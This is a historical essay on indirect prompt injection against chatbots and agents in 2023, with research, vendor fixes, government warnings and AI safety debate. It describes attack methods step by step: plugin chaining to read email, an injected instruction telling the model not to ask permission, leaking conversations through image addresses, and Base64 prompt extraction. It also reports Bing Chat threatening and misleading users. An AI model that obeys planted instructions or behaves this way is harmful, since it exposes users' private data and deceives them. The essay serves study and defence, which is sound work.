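The team did not report a success rate for any of the demonstrations. In the February version, they acknowledged that an injection might work only rarely but argued that the possible damage still justified concern. In May, they explained why they had not measured success rates. An attack on a chatbot unfolds over a conversation, so a proper test would have to vary the user's questions, the topic and the wording of the injection, and check whether the manipulation lasted through the follow-up questions. They left this for later work. Bing Chat was even harder to test because Microsoft kept changing the product and outsiders could not control the randomness in its answers.

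If a web page can make a chatbot ask the user for a credit card number even once, the barrier between the page and the user's conversation has failed, and a company that relied on that barrier needs to know. But the company can't learn from a single transcript how often the attack works, whether next month's model is safer, or whether a defence has helped.

The team also did not test their attacks on users, although several of the attacks need a person to give up a name or click on a link. They admitted that the chatbot sometimes asked so bluntly that people might become suspicious, but pointed to other research in which people followed a chatbot's advice despite knowing it was a chatbot.

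Their strongest claim was that processing retrieved text "can act as arbitrary code execution". In security, this term means that an outsider can run any program they like on a computer, which is one of the worst things that can go wrong with it. The comparison is apt in that an injection can control which tools an assistant uses and what it does with them. But it overstates the outsider's power, because they can reach only the tools that the developer has connected, and the model has to follow the injected instructions each time, which GPT-3 frequently failed to do.

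The paper nevertheless impressed other researchers. Willison, in *Compromising LLMs*, a short post from August 2023, called it the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks he had seen. The team presented it as a poster at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning that year and published it formally in November at AISec, a workshop on AI and security in Copenhagen. According to ACM (2023), the society behind the workshop, the reviewers chose it as the best paper submitted. The published version lists Abdelnabi first and Greshake second, the reverse of the preprint's order. Its abstract also makes a slightly smaller claim, changing May's description of how the team investigated the impacts from "systematically" to "broadly", which describes the evidence better.

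### Why the team expected no quick fix

The team told OpenAI and Microsoft about the attacks after seeing them work on Bing Chat. The February version of the paper was already public by then, whereas Preamble had told OpenAI before going public. Neither approach led to a repair, and in August 2023 Koltermann wrote that the companies had not been able to fix the vulnerabilities fully because they were so complex.

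One obvious defence is to remove instructions from a page before the main model reads it, and the May version explains why this is difficult. A simple filtering model not trained to follow instructions is hard to hijack, but it may miss an instruction encoded in Base64. A model capable of decoding the text may also follow the instruction, as Willison had warned in 2022.

The researchers considered a supervising model that never reads the retrieved text and judges only the assistant's behaviour. It might catch a scam but would have trouble with a false summary, because checking the summary means reading the source, which may contain the injection. They thought the most promising idea was to look inside the assistant's model for unusual patterns in how it arrives at its predictions, but nobody had yet tested this against an attacker trying to evade it.

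In his March essay, Greshake used Rice's theorem to argue that no filter can always tell whether a text will turn a language model against its user. The theorem, a result from the theory of computation, implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will do some particular thing. Greshake treated the text a model reads as a program, because a model can carry out computations described in ordinary language. His example was a passage encrypted with a key that the model has and the filter lacks.

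The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but Greshake admitted that similar results have not stopped progress in other fields, where tools only have to handle the programs that people actually write. He replied that an attacker will deliberately choose the cases that a filter handles badly. That is a fair answer, but a cautious filter could still refuse anything it cannot read, including every encrypted passage, without contradicting the theorem. The assistant would then be unable to use some harmless text. Greshake came close to this position himself when he asked whether a model could be both useful and robust to injection, and said that nobody knew.

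OpenAI was more hopeful. In early March it published ChatML, a format for role tags, and wrote in the documentation that the tags offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. Greshake took the wording as an admission that OpenAI had not solved them yet. He assumed that Bing Chat already used the format, though he couldn't confirm it, and he doubted that even models trained with such tags from the start would be fully safe.

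### Predictions about agents

In the two versions, the team made several predictions about search engines and chatbots. They expected websites to use injections to push their products and hide competitors, propagandists to use them to distort summaries, and attackers to put them into images. They tested image injections on small open models that could process pictures. They had "some success" in changing the models' behaviour and left it to others to find more reliable methods.

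In February, the team expected that developers would give assistants a lasting memory, which an injection could use to survive a reset, and that assistants handling email automatically would pass injections on to one another. In May, they added that a model's tendency to look for evidence supporting an injected claim would become more dangerous as systems gained autonomy. They described their work as a first step towards studying autonomous agents. For further research, they suggested investigating whether an injection might spread from one agent to another in a cooperating group, whether an agent that plans and reflects on its own output might produce new injections for itself, and whether a compromised agent might deceive the model that supervises it.

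Abdelnabi told CyberWire that when the team wrote the first version of the paper, assistants able to read and send email seemed "a bit of sci-fi". Six weeks later she said that such products already existed, and questioned whether their developers were ready for the safety problems.

In the May version, the team wrote that discussions of the safety of language models were "sometimes driven by futuristic risks", such as power-seeking AI, the AI safety community's central worry. They agreed that such risks were worth evaluating, but stressed that their own attacks worked with existing technology and could harm people immediately. Greshake had connected the two problems more closely in his March essay. He wrote that injection might prove harder to solve than alignment, because even humans with good values can fall for manipulation, for example by religious sects.

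## Attacks on deployed chatbots and the first official warnings, March to December 2023

On 1 March, in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Willison (2023) linked to Greshake's demonstration and called letting chatbots read arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble". Greshake's team had kept its injections off the public web, but other people soon posted their own. The AI researcher Mark Riedl added white-on-white text to his academic profile page asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. According to Willison, Bing then did so when answering questions about him.

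Bing found Riedl's text through an ordinary search, a route the team had expected to work but never tested. This is only an anecdote, and Riedl had put the text on his own page as a joke.

### Plugins, and the worst that could happen

On 23 March OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services such as Expedia, a travel site, and Zapier, through which it could read a user's email. The announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), has one sentence about injection. OpenAI's red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) found that plugins released without safeguards could "perform sophisticated prompt injection", send spam and fraudulent email, bypass safety restrictions, or misuse the information ChatGPT sent them. OpenAI gave these findings as a reason for starting with a small group of users.

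The sentence is about malicious plugins and doesn't mention honest plugins that fetch a stranger's web page, but in both cases the instructions come from a third party through a tool. So OpenAI knew about indirect injection through tools by 23 March 2023, one month after the first paper.

OpenAI also built a web browsing plugin that could make only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page, and could not submit forms. The company wrote that this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. An attacker could still steal data by getting the plugin to request a web address that contained it.

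Willison published *Prompt injection: What's the worst that can happen?* on 14 April. He was concerned about assistants with tools, such as a prototype that let its developer, Justin Alvey, tell his phone to search his email and send replies. Alvey had shared part of his prompt, which marked each side of a conversation with the plain words "User" and "Assistant", and anyone could type those words in an email. Willison asked what the assistant would do with a message that told it to forward Alvey's most interesting emails to a stranger and then delete them. He did not test this on Alvey's assistant, but he saw nothing in the design to prevent it.

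Willison tested an attack on his own plugin, which let ChatGPT query a user's database. If someone installed it alongside an email plugin, an email could tell ChatGPT to look up customers' addresses and put them into a link with an attractive label. Clicking the link would send the addresses to the attacker. Willison thought OpenAI was probably alert to such attacks, since it ran its browsing and code tools separately from the other plugins. He worried most about the growing number of possible plugin combinations.

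GPT-4 took the system prompt separately from the user's text, but Willison could still override it. He told GPT-4 in the system prompt to translate everything into French. Then he typed text laid out like a conversation, containing a new system instruction and the start of a reply, and GPT-4 answered like a pirate.

Willison suggested that an application show its users the full text it sends to the model and ask them before doing anything dangerous, such as sending an email. He admitted that an injection could still trick the user into clicking a link. He thought the best protection for the time being was for developers to understand the problem.

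The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023), quoted the passage about Riedl and called these "some of the problems to actually worry about". VentureBeat's *How prompt injection can hijack autonomous AI agents like Auto-GPT* applied the warning to a new kind of program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps. It also reported that Willison had demonstrated an injection "guaranteed to work 100% of the time", but Willison had actually said that he had never seen a defence guaranteed to do so. The security engineer Joseph Thacker told VentureBeat that such attacks were worth discussing but would not be "any kind of large existential threat".

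### A web page that could read email

Within weeks there were working attacks on real plugins. Many came from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red. In May he showed that when a plugin for summarising YouTube videos passed ChatGPT a transcript with an instruction at the end, ChatGPT would follow the instruction.

A few days later he used one plugin to control another. In Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, he describes a user who asks ChatGPT to open a web page with a plugin called WebPilot. The page contains instructions for ChatGPT to find the user's latest email, summarise it in 20 words, add the summary to a web address and open that address. ChatGPT calls the Zapier plugin to read the email. It then calls WebPilot again to open the new address, which sends the summary to the attacker's server. ChatGPT sometimes stopped to ask for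 permission, so Rehberger added an instruction not to ask.

Greshake's team had demonstrated this kind of attack on a mock email assistant, but Rehberger did it with products that people could install. Willison (2023) called it the first working demonstration he had seen of a plugin attack that stole private data. Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm such actions while logged in. A confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because ChatGPT could have followed an injected instruction to open it.

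A reporter reproduced part of Rehberger's work for Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* (2023). He added an instruction to a copy of an article and asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the article, then used Expedia to search for flights from Seattle to Hawaii, but did not book anything. He also tried a tool Greshake had made that adds invisible praise from an invented recruiter to a CV. ChatGPT quoted the praise and recommended the candidate.

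The reporter thought that injections might work half the time or less, but that even a 10 percent success rate would be enough for a thief with many targets. This was an impression from a few trials, and nobody had measured the rate on these plugins.

According to Willison, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that "a whole new paradigm would be needed to solve prompt injections 10/10 times" and that language models might never be suitable for some purposes. In June, when OpenAI gave developers a standard way to connect GPT-4 to their own tools, it advised them to use information only from trusted tools and to have users confirm actions such as sending email. The confirmation step would have helped against Rehberger's email attack. The advice about trusted tools is harder to apply, because a trusted search tool still returns pages written by strangers.

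### Data in the address of an image

An attacker could sometimes get the data out without a plugin. Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which one line can make the chat window display an image from a given web address. The user's browser then requests the image from the server at that address, and the server can record the full address, including any data added to the end.

The injected text instructs the model to summarise the conversation, encode the summary and put it at the end of an image address on the attacker's server. The model only has to write one line of text. When the chat window displays the answer, it requests the image from that address, which sends the summary to the attacker without a click from the user. The image can be a single transparent pixel.

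Roman Samoilenko found this leak in ChatGPT at the end of March, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later. Samoilenko built a web page that added an injection to any text a visitor copied from it (Willison, 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*). The attack began when the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT. Once plugins could fetch web pages, the attacker no longer needed a user to paste text.

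In Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger describes the same leak in Microsoft's chatbot. His injection took over the chatbot immediately and made it print a line saying so. Two turns later, the chatbot sent out a summary that included a secret from elsewhere on the page. He pointed out that an attacker wouldn't need to own the page, because the injection could be in a comment or an advertisement. Microsoft fixed the leak with a content security policy, a list of the sites a browser may load images from. Rehberger found four addresses on the list, all belonging to Bing, and his attacks stopped working.

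Anthropic's chatbot Claude leaked data in the same way when a user uploaded a file containing an injection. Embrace the Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* (2023) reports that Anthropic stopped loading images automatically and added a button for displaying them. Rehberger thought this was imperfect, since a user who clicks the button still sends the data.

Google's chatbot Bard already had a content security policy when it gained access to users' email and documents in September. But the policy allowed any address belonging to Google, and Google lets people run their own small programs at such addresses. With help from Thacker and Greshake, Rehberger wrote a program that saved whatever it received, then put an injection in a Google document. An attacker can share a document with somebody who never asked for it, and if Bard retrieved it while talking with the victim,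 Bard would send part of the conversation to the program. Rehberger reports in Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard* that he needed ten attempts to get the injection's wording right. Google fixed the flaw without changing the policy, so he guessed that it had begun to filter data out of image addresses.

| Chatbot | Rehberger's report | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April | Microsoft told him of a fix on 15 June |
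| ChatGPT | 9 April | OpenAI planned no change, then added a partial fix in December |
| Claude | 12 July | Anthropic closed the report on 26 July |
| Bard | 19 September | Google confirmed a fix on 19 October |

These fixes were fairly quick because they didn't require solving prompt injection. The companies changed what the chat window would load, but the model could still follow a stranger's instructions. An attacker who found another way to get data out could reuse the same injection.

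### Reports the companies rejected

Rehberger recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins* that OpenAI told him displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Images are useful in a chatbot, and when he first reported the leak, the victim usually had to paste in the attacker's text. But Rehberger warned OpenAI that plugins would allow remote attacks. He later wrote, in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, that a fix in April would have been simple and cheap. Microsoft's fix supports his claim that the engineering was simple, although a similar list of allowed sources would have prevented ChatGPT from showing images from most of the web.

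On 12 December Rehberger published another demonstration, a customised version of ChatGPT called "The Thief". It offered the user a game of noughts and crosses, asked for an email address and password, and sent them to his server through an image address. Here the attacker had built the application instead of planting text in something it read. SecurityWeek reported in *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* (2023) that OpenAI began to address the leak soon afterwards, eight months after the first report.

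OpenAI's web application now checked with a server whether an image address was safe before loading it. In Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger tested 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed the check, which was enough to send out the word "hi" one letter at a time. The iPhone app did not have the check.

OpenAI did not explain how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger describes a later version of the check in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written almost three years after his first report. That version allows addresses OpenAI's web crawler has already found, but an attacker with a large enough website could still spell out a message by choosing among existing pages.

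Google rejected a different report from Rehberger as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". The report was about a Google Docs feature that rewrote a user's text. A planted sentence could make the feature replace a passage with a false malware warning and a phone number to call. A Google spokesperson told Avram Piltch, for Tom's Hardware's *Google Docs AI Open to Prompt Injection Attacks*, that the output could not harm a user's security because it was "non-executable text" that could not send data out of the document.

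Piltch replied that the danger was what a person might do after reading the text, such as calling a scammer or relying on a changed figure in a financial report. He got the feature to change Einstein's birth date, though the same injection often failed. The feature also made things up without any injection, including Einstein's lifelong love of ice cream, so users already had reason to check the result, but an injection lets an attacker choose the error. Google was right that this feature could not leak data, but it did not address the risk of scams.

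Google was much quicker to accept that a leak was a security problem. When Rehberger reported the image leak in a Google product for developers, the company confirmed 22 minutes later that it would fix the problem, according to Embrace the Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. Google may have counted stolen data as a security bug and a misleading answer as a quality problem, which would explain its two decisions. Greshake and colleagues had listed both among the harms of indirect injection.

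The dispute over Writer.com, a writing assistant for companies, was about whether customers were exposed at all. Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor put an injection in white text on a web page. If a user added the page as a source for a report and also uploaded a confidential file, Writer's answer would include an image whose address contained text from the file. In their test, the file held invented names, salaries and US social security numbers. Writer had a content security policy too, but it allowed images from CloudFront, an Amazon service where the attackers could host their own images.

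PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) includes the correspondence with Writer. The researchers contacted the company on 29 November and sent videos of the attack. On 5 December Writer answered that this was not a security issue, because real customer accounts could not access websites. The researchers replied that paid accounts were also vulnerable, and heard nothing more. They published on 15 December, and by 19 December Writer no longer displayed images or clickable links of this kind. The timing suggests that publicity helped, though Writer may already have been working on a fix.

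Willison thought the exchange showed how hard people found it to understand the vulnerability, even after a clear explanation. In an interview with RedMonk that month, he described a mistake he considered common, confusing moderation (keeping a model from saying bad things) with security. He had found an example a week earlier in Purple Llama, a collection of safety tools from Meta. Its documents mentioned prompt injection once and described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions.

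### Tests on 36 applications

Rehberger and Greshake examined one product at a time. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, tried to find out how common the weakness was. They first tried known attacks on ten commercial applications and partly succeeded on only two. Many applications treated the user's text as material to analyse, so they analysed commands instead of following them. One application, which weighed the pros and cons of a decision, first rephrased the user's text, which removed the attack's formatting. Others accepted only certain formats or timed out before showing a result.

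The researchers then wrote a program, HouYi, to get past these obstacles. It built each attack from three parts: ordinary text that suited the application, a separator to make the model treat the earlier task as finished, and the attacker's request. HouYi used a language model to infer an application's purpose from its answers. It then wrote an attack, checked the response and revised the attack until it worked.

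The attack succeeded against 31 of the 36 applications tested (86.1 percent). Success meant extracting the developer's instructions or getting the application to do unrelated work at the developer's expense. Ten companies confirmed the findings, among them Notion, which has millions of users.

The attacker in these tests was the person typing, so this was direct injection. Liu and colleagues knew the work by Greshake and colleagues and explicitly excluded attacks through poisoned outside content. Their 86.1 percent is the share of applications that failed at least once, and doesn't measure how often a planted web page would work. HouYi revised its text based on the application's responses. An attacker who plants a page usually can't do that with the victim's assistant, although they could practise on their own account. But the result shows that an application's surrounding code, which had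 stopped most of the simple attacks, was poor protection against a persistent attacker.

### Standards bodies and governments

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of the most serious software vulnerabilities, put prompt injection first in its new list for language model applications. The entry covered both direct and indirect injection. In slides for a later talk, Endres claimed that the entry was based on his team's research. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is more plausible because Greshake was one of the list's authors.

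Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued a warning on 18 July, less than five months after the first paper, and published an English translation, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), three days later. BSI used the researchers' term and called the problem an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. Dominicus, in *Indirect prompt injections in KI-basierten Apps*, summarises BSI's reasoning that people use text both to inform and to give orders, and that language models bring this ambiguity into computing. BSI also warned, Haas reports in *Attacks using AI that are almost undetectable* (2023), that users would hardly be able to detect such attacks and that plugins increased the danger. CISPA traces the agency's interest to the February paper.

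In August, Greshake and colleagues presented their work at Black Hat, a large security conference. Their slides covered the threats from language models in order, from misaligned models to direct injection and then indirect injection. The slides showed attacks on Bing, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and listed worms and networks of hijacked assistants as future attacks.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published two blog posts on 30 August. In one, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C imagines a bank whose customers can ask an assistant about their spending. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference field. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the reference and sends their money to the attacker. David C wrote that there were "no surefire mitigations" yet and that the problem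 might be inherent in the technology. He advised organisations to design each system so that they could accept the worst outcome its permissions allowed.

His colleague Martin R gave similar advice in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, which the agency published the same day. He suggested using fixed rules outside the model to block damaging actions. But he defined prompt injection as something a user does, so the two posts disagreed about who the attacker was. His definition doesn't cover the case of the bank customer, who typed an innocent question.

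David C also wrote that developers had already seen attempted attacks, and linked to an account by the software company Honeycomb. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency warns of potentially fundamental flaw in AI technology* that Honeycomb had kept its model away from user data because it did not want a system that its users could reprogram. These attempts apparently came from people typing into the product. Neither post cited a real criminal attack using indirect injection, and the bank example was hypothetical.

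## How AI safety researchers received the problem, 2023 to 2024

Bing Chat had already alarmed AI safety researchers in February 2023, before Greshake's team had access to it. Users were posting conversations in which it insulted them, argued about the date or threatened them, apparently without anyone having planted instructions for it to read. In the middle of the month Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who writes on LessWrong as evhub, collected screenshots in a post called *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Safety researchers call an AI system "misaligned" when it does not do what the people it works for intend. The behaviour Hubinger described seemed to come from the model itself. Greshake's team would soon describe a different problem with the same chatbot, which was that it followed instructions from strangers.

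### Prompt injection in the LessWrong post

In one of Hubinger's examples, a user had published Bing Chat's confidential rules on Twitter. The chatbot found the tweet, told him that the rules were more important than not harming him, and asked him not to hack it again. In another, a user asked where a film was showing nearby. Bing Chat insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and complained that they had not been a good user. Hubinger was not certain that every screenshot was real, but he thought their shared repetitive style would be hard for a person to fake.

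He judged these failures worse than the ChatGPT jailbreaks he had seen. He was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have done the fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how an already trained model behaves. His "scary hypothesis" was that Bing Chat used a larger model than ChatGPT and that such failures become harder to remove as models grow more capable.

In the post, Hubinger mentioned prompt injection only in an example of the chatbot's hostility. One user reported that Bing Chat began calling them its enemy when they pointed out that it was vulnerable to prompt injection. Hubinger did not list the vulnerability as a separate failure. The published rules were also connected to prompt injection. In the days after the launch, Ars Technica ran the headline "AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack", which Willison (2024) includes in a timeline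 in *Notes from Bing Chat*. Those attacks came from people typing into the chatbot.

Another example is closer to indirect prompt injection. A user asked Bing Chat to translate some text and was startled when it identified the source, even though the user had removed the reference. If Bing Chat found the source by searching, then material from outside the conversation had changed how it treated the user, although nobody had written that material as an instruction.

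The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shortened Hubinger's list in *AI #1* and praised it for compiling the clearest examples of "unintended worrisome behaviors". Willison, who was outside the safety community and had named prompt injection five months earlier, wrote that February about Bing Chat's invented financial figures and its habit of telling users that they were wrong about plain facts. In 2024 he called the episode "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI". He could see both prompt injection and manipulative behaviour in the product, and the two communities differed mostly in which problem they thought needed explaining.

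### Retrieved text as a "wild card"

Some comments on the post came much closer to Greshake's subject. Gwern Branwen proposed that Bing Chat, which many users called Sydney after its internal name, was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had prepared in a hurry. He suggested that Microsoft had fine-tuned it on sample dialogues but skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. He called the product's ability to insert new web searches into the prompt a "wild card". He later noted that the lack of RLHF had been confirmed.

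Gwern was making a milder point here than in the comparison with unsigned code that Greshake quoted. He used retrieval to explain why the chatbot's personality was so erratic, and the web pages involved were ordinary.

Another comment describes a loop in which journalists and users wrote about Sydney, search engines indexed what they wrote, and Bing Chat could then retrieve descriptions of itself and imitate them. The comment calls Sydney "immortal" because any later model that searches for news about AI could adopt the character. A follow-up a year and a half later mentions reports of similar personas in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft Copilot. These reports are weak evidence for the loop, since those models may have learned about Sydney from their training data instead of from search results.

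Greshake saw something similar in March, when Bing Chat read a news article about his name-stealing attack and seemed to start carrying it out. Nobody had planted an instruction in either case. The LessWrong commenters and the researchers in Saarbrücken had found the same weakness. A model can take its behaviour, as well as its facts, from the text it retrieves. Greshake's team also considered an attacker who exploits this deliberately.

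The commenters also used direct prompt injection to find out what Microsoft had built. One got Bing Chat to summarise a sample conversation stored in its hidden instructions. The full text was harder to extract because it seemed to contain special tokens that ended the reply early, but asking for it in Base64 got around this. Others doubted that such leaks proved much, since a model will readily make up text that looks like a system prompt. A leaked prompt that identified the model as GPT-4 might therefore be no more reliable than the guesses people were already making.

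One commenter believed that Microsoft had deliberately trained Sydney to be a little aggressive towards people who seemed to be attempting an injection, which would have made the hostility a side effect of a security measure. Someone replied that nobody outside Microsoft knew how the company had trained the model, and that the claim probably rested on the same doubtful leaks.

One reader suggested telling Bing Chat that seeing a certain actor's name would put the user's life in danger, then provoking it by talking about prompt injection to see whether it would write the name. Somebody tried this in about five conversations. Bing Chat's replies sounded annoyed and it ended most of the conversations, but it never wrote the name. Another reader objected that the test could not reveal a goal, because a language model only continues the text it is given. Five conversations were also too few to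 settle the question. The experiment does show that these readers thought talking about injection might bring out the model's character.

### Millière's argument

Nine months later, the philosopher Millière (2023) argued in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that attacks through the prompt are central to the alignment problem. He calls a system aligned if its outputs follow a chosen set of norms. For language models, he takes these to be helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which many developers train for. The definition concerns only behaviour, so he does not need to ask whether a model has values or intentions. It is also demanding, because a model that follows the norms with ordinary users but breaks them under attack does not count as aligned.

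Most of what Millière calls prompt injection is jailbreaking. He explains its success through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains some English sentences, each with its French translation, and then one more English sentence. The model has to work out the rule that turns each English sentence into its French translation, and apply its estimate of that rule to the last sentence. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so what it learns lasts only as long as the examples remain in its input.

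Several groups of researchers had found signs that this process resembles training. In ordinary training, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. Von Oswald and colleagues, whose 2023 work Millière relies on most, suggested that a model can do something similar internally as it reads, by grouping parts of the prompt into inputs and targets, like a small training set, and improving its predictions on them. They called this "mesa-optimisation".

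Millière concludes that a prompt can act as temporary fine-tuning. If so, an attacker can use one to make a model "unlearn" its safety training for the length of a conversation. He cites three results in support:

- Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on as few as 100 harmful questions and answers, after which it broke its safety rules in over 99 percent of new tests.
- Wei, Wang and Wang got harmful answers without any fine-tuning, by putting a few examples of harmful answers in the prompt.
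- Kotha and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes which task a model thinks it is doing and leaves its earlier abilities in place, so that a prompt can bring them back.

Many jailbreaks contain no examples. Millière hypothesizes that in these, a role or fictional setting may point the model to a type of speaker found in its training data, along with that speaker's habits. He also points out that the model's norms conflict. In one well-known jailbreak, the user asks the model to play a late grandmother who used to recite the recipe for napalm at bedtime. The attack exploits the conflict between the model's training to comfort a grieving user and its training to withhold the recipe.

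He concludes that developers could not remove the vulnerability without badly damaging the product, because in-context learning makes these models useful for so many tasks. He also expects longer inputs to make the problem worse, because they give an attacker more room. When he wrote, GPT-4 could take up to 32,000 tokens and Anthropic's Claude 2 up to 100,000.

Millière also didn't think a low success rate would be much comfort, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 460 attempts would be about 99 percent (1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because variants of a failed attack may all fail for the same reason, but the arithmetic explains why he and Willison both refused to call a defence a solution if it only usually worked.

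### Does it apply to planted instructions?

Millière mentions indirect injection once, in a reply to the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. They had argued in 2023 that agents built on language models make an AI catastrophe less likely, because people give these agents goals in plain language, the agents' parameters do not change as they work, and their separate parts are easier to inspect. They were considering catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system, and set aside those caused by a malicious person. Millière answers that a system in real use also has to resist bad instructions, and that an attacker can plant these in web pages an agent is likely to read, as Greshake and colleagues had shown.

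His reply exposes a gap in the optimistic argument, because an agent that takes its goals in plain language can also take them from a stranger. But his explanation of why attacks work fits jailbreaks better than indirect injection. When an assistant forwards a contract because of an instruction in a stranger's email, it mistakes the stranger's request for the user's. Its training to refuse harmful requests hasn't failed, because forwarding a contract is a normal task and would be right if the user had asked for it. A model perfectly trained to withhold napalm recipes could therefore still make this mistake.

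A simpler part of Millière's account explains indirect prompt injection better. He describes how fine-tuning turned models that only continued text into models that follow instructions without needing examples. An attacker who plants an instruction exploits that training directly. This explanation doesn't depend on whether in-context learning resembles gradient descent. That is an advantage because, as Millière acknowledges, most of the formal evidence for the resemblance comes from very small models on artificial tasks.

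The 2026 findings by Ye and colleagues about style and role tags fit Millière's suggestion that a prompt can call up a type of speaker. The findings do not test his claim about temporary fine-tuning, because Ye and colleagues did not study how models learn from examples.

Millière's prediction that a model's ability to learn from a prompt couldn't be separated from its vulnerability to injection without severe damage to its usefulness has held up less well. The ready-made injections in the same 2026 tests mostly failed, and the models that resisted them could still learn from a prompt. Developers had evidently weakened the link between the ability and the vulnerability without giving up the ability, so his prediction needs more evidence than he had in 2023. A determined attacker might still have got through, so the tests don't refute his weaker claim that nobody has a fail-safe defence.

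The stronger claim is also open to doubt on logical grounds, because answering a question about a web page requires a model to use the information on the page but does not require it to follow instructions there. Good human assistants routinely read letters from strangers this way, and nobody has shown that a language model could not learn to do the same.

Millière saw early that new features would bring new routes for attacks. He noted that Bailey and colleagues and Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already attacked models through images in 2023, so letting models take images as input would add to the problem. He also argued that regulators should take into account that anyone who can send a model text can attack it, even if its parameters are private, as companies such as OpenAI keep theirs, partly for safety. This applies even more to indirect injection, because the attacker doesn't need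 an account.

### An alignment problem or a security problem

In the same month that Bing Chat appeared, the blogger Boucher (2023) discussed prompt injection and alignment together in *AI Alignment & "Malicious" Use*. He had been reading about the origins of the term "prompt injection" and noticed that it was often defined as malicious. Next to one such definition, he quoted the researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment, under which an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

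On that definition, it is unclear whether an assistant that forwards the contract is misaligned, because an aligned assistant and a misaligned one could both send the same email. If the assistant was trying to serve the user and mistook the stranger's sentence for the user's wish, it is aligned but confused, like an employee who falls for a forged memo. If it was only ever trying to carry out the latest instruction, it was never aligned with the user, and seemed to be only because nobody else was giving it instructions. The evidence that models mix up speakers favours the first reading, at least where the injection imitates the user's style. Someone who doubts that a language model tries to do anything may prefer Millière's behavioural definition, which counts both assistants as failures.

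The choice affects what people work on. AI safety researchers commonly worry that a model will acquire a bad goal in training and pursue it wherever it is deployed, possibly while hiding it. An injected goal comes from outside the model, for example in an email, and the assistant usually goes back to normal once the email is deleted, unless it has copied the text into its memory. This is a serious reason to treat injection as a separate and smaller problem, and it would explain why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini left malicious people out of their analysis. A commenter on Hubinger's post made the argument more bluntly, calling most reports of misbehaving chatbots "cheesy" because a person had worked hard to cause the misbehaviour, and nobody expects other tools, or even human beings, to withstand that much misuse. Bing Chat worried him more because it seemed to misbehave by accident.

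The commenter was thinking of users who coax a chatbot into saying something bad. His objection is much weaker when the user has done nothing wrong. If an email assistant forwards the contract, the result looks the same to its user whatever the cause. The attacker may also give very little instruction. In Greshake's tests, the injection gave Bing Chat the aim of discrediting a newspaper, and the chatbot found the evidence itself. An agent that can work out how to reach a bad goal is an AI safety concern whether the goal came from training or from a web page.

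Researchers may also have left injection aside because they thought better training might remove it. Commenters on Hubinger's post disagreed about this. One reader wrote that if Microsoft had simply skipped RLHF, then at least Sydney was no evidence that OpenAI's method fails as models grow. The thread also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to train the model more before releasing it.

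A commenter replied to that reader that people had already broken ChatGPT, which did have the training, and drew a comparison with the history of computer security. In 1996 a famous article, *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit*, explained how to take over programs written in the language C by giving them more input than they had room for. Experts had known of such flaws since the 1960s. The commenter imagined C programmers insisting that they could patch each example and didn't need to change languages, while attackers kept finding new ones for three decades. This was a security argument about the model, made on an AI safety forum, and it resembles Glyph's point from 2022 about the limits of testing.

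After *The New York Times* published a long conversation in which Bing Chat declared its love for a reporter, Microsoft patched the chatbot by adding lines to its system prompt. The new lines instructed it to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience, and not to be accusatory or impolite. Millière reports that its behaviour became much more acceptable. But rules about topics and manners do not stop an injection from making the chatbot ask for the user's name.

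If nobody can make the model reliable, developers can still limit what it can do, as David C advised in August 2023. An AI safety researcher could reasonably set the problem aside and leave that work to security engineers, who have more practice at it. Such limits would have blocked most of Rehberger's thefts, but they have to loosen as people give agents more to do. The advice also assumes that the model may act against its user at any time. AI safety researchers who want to deploy models they can't fully trust must make the same assumption, so the two groups may need similar tools.

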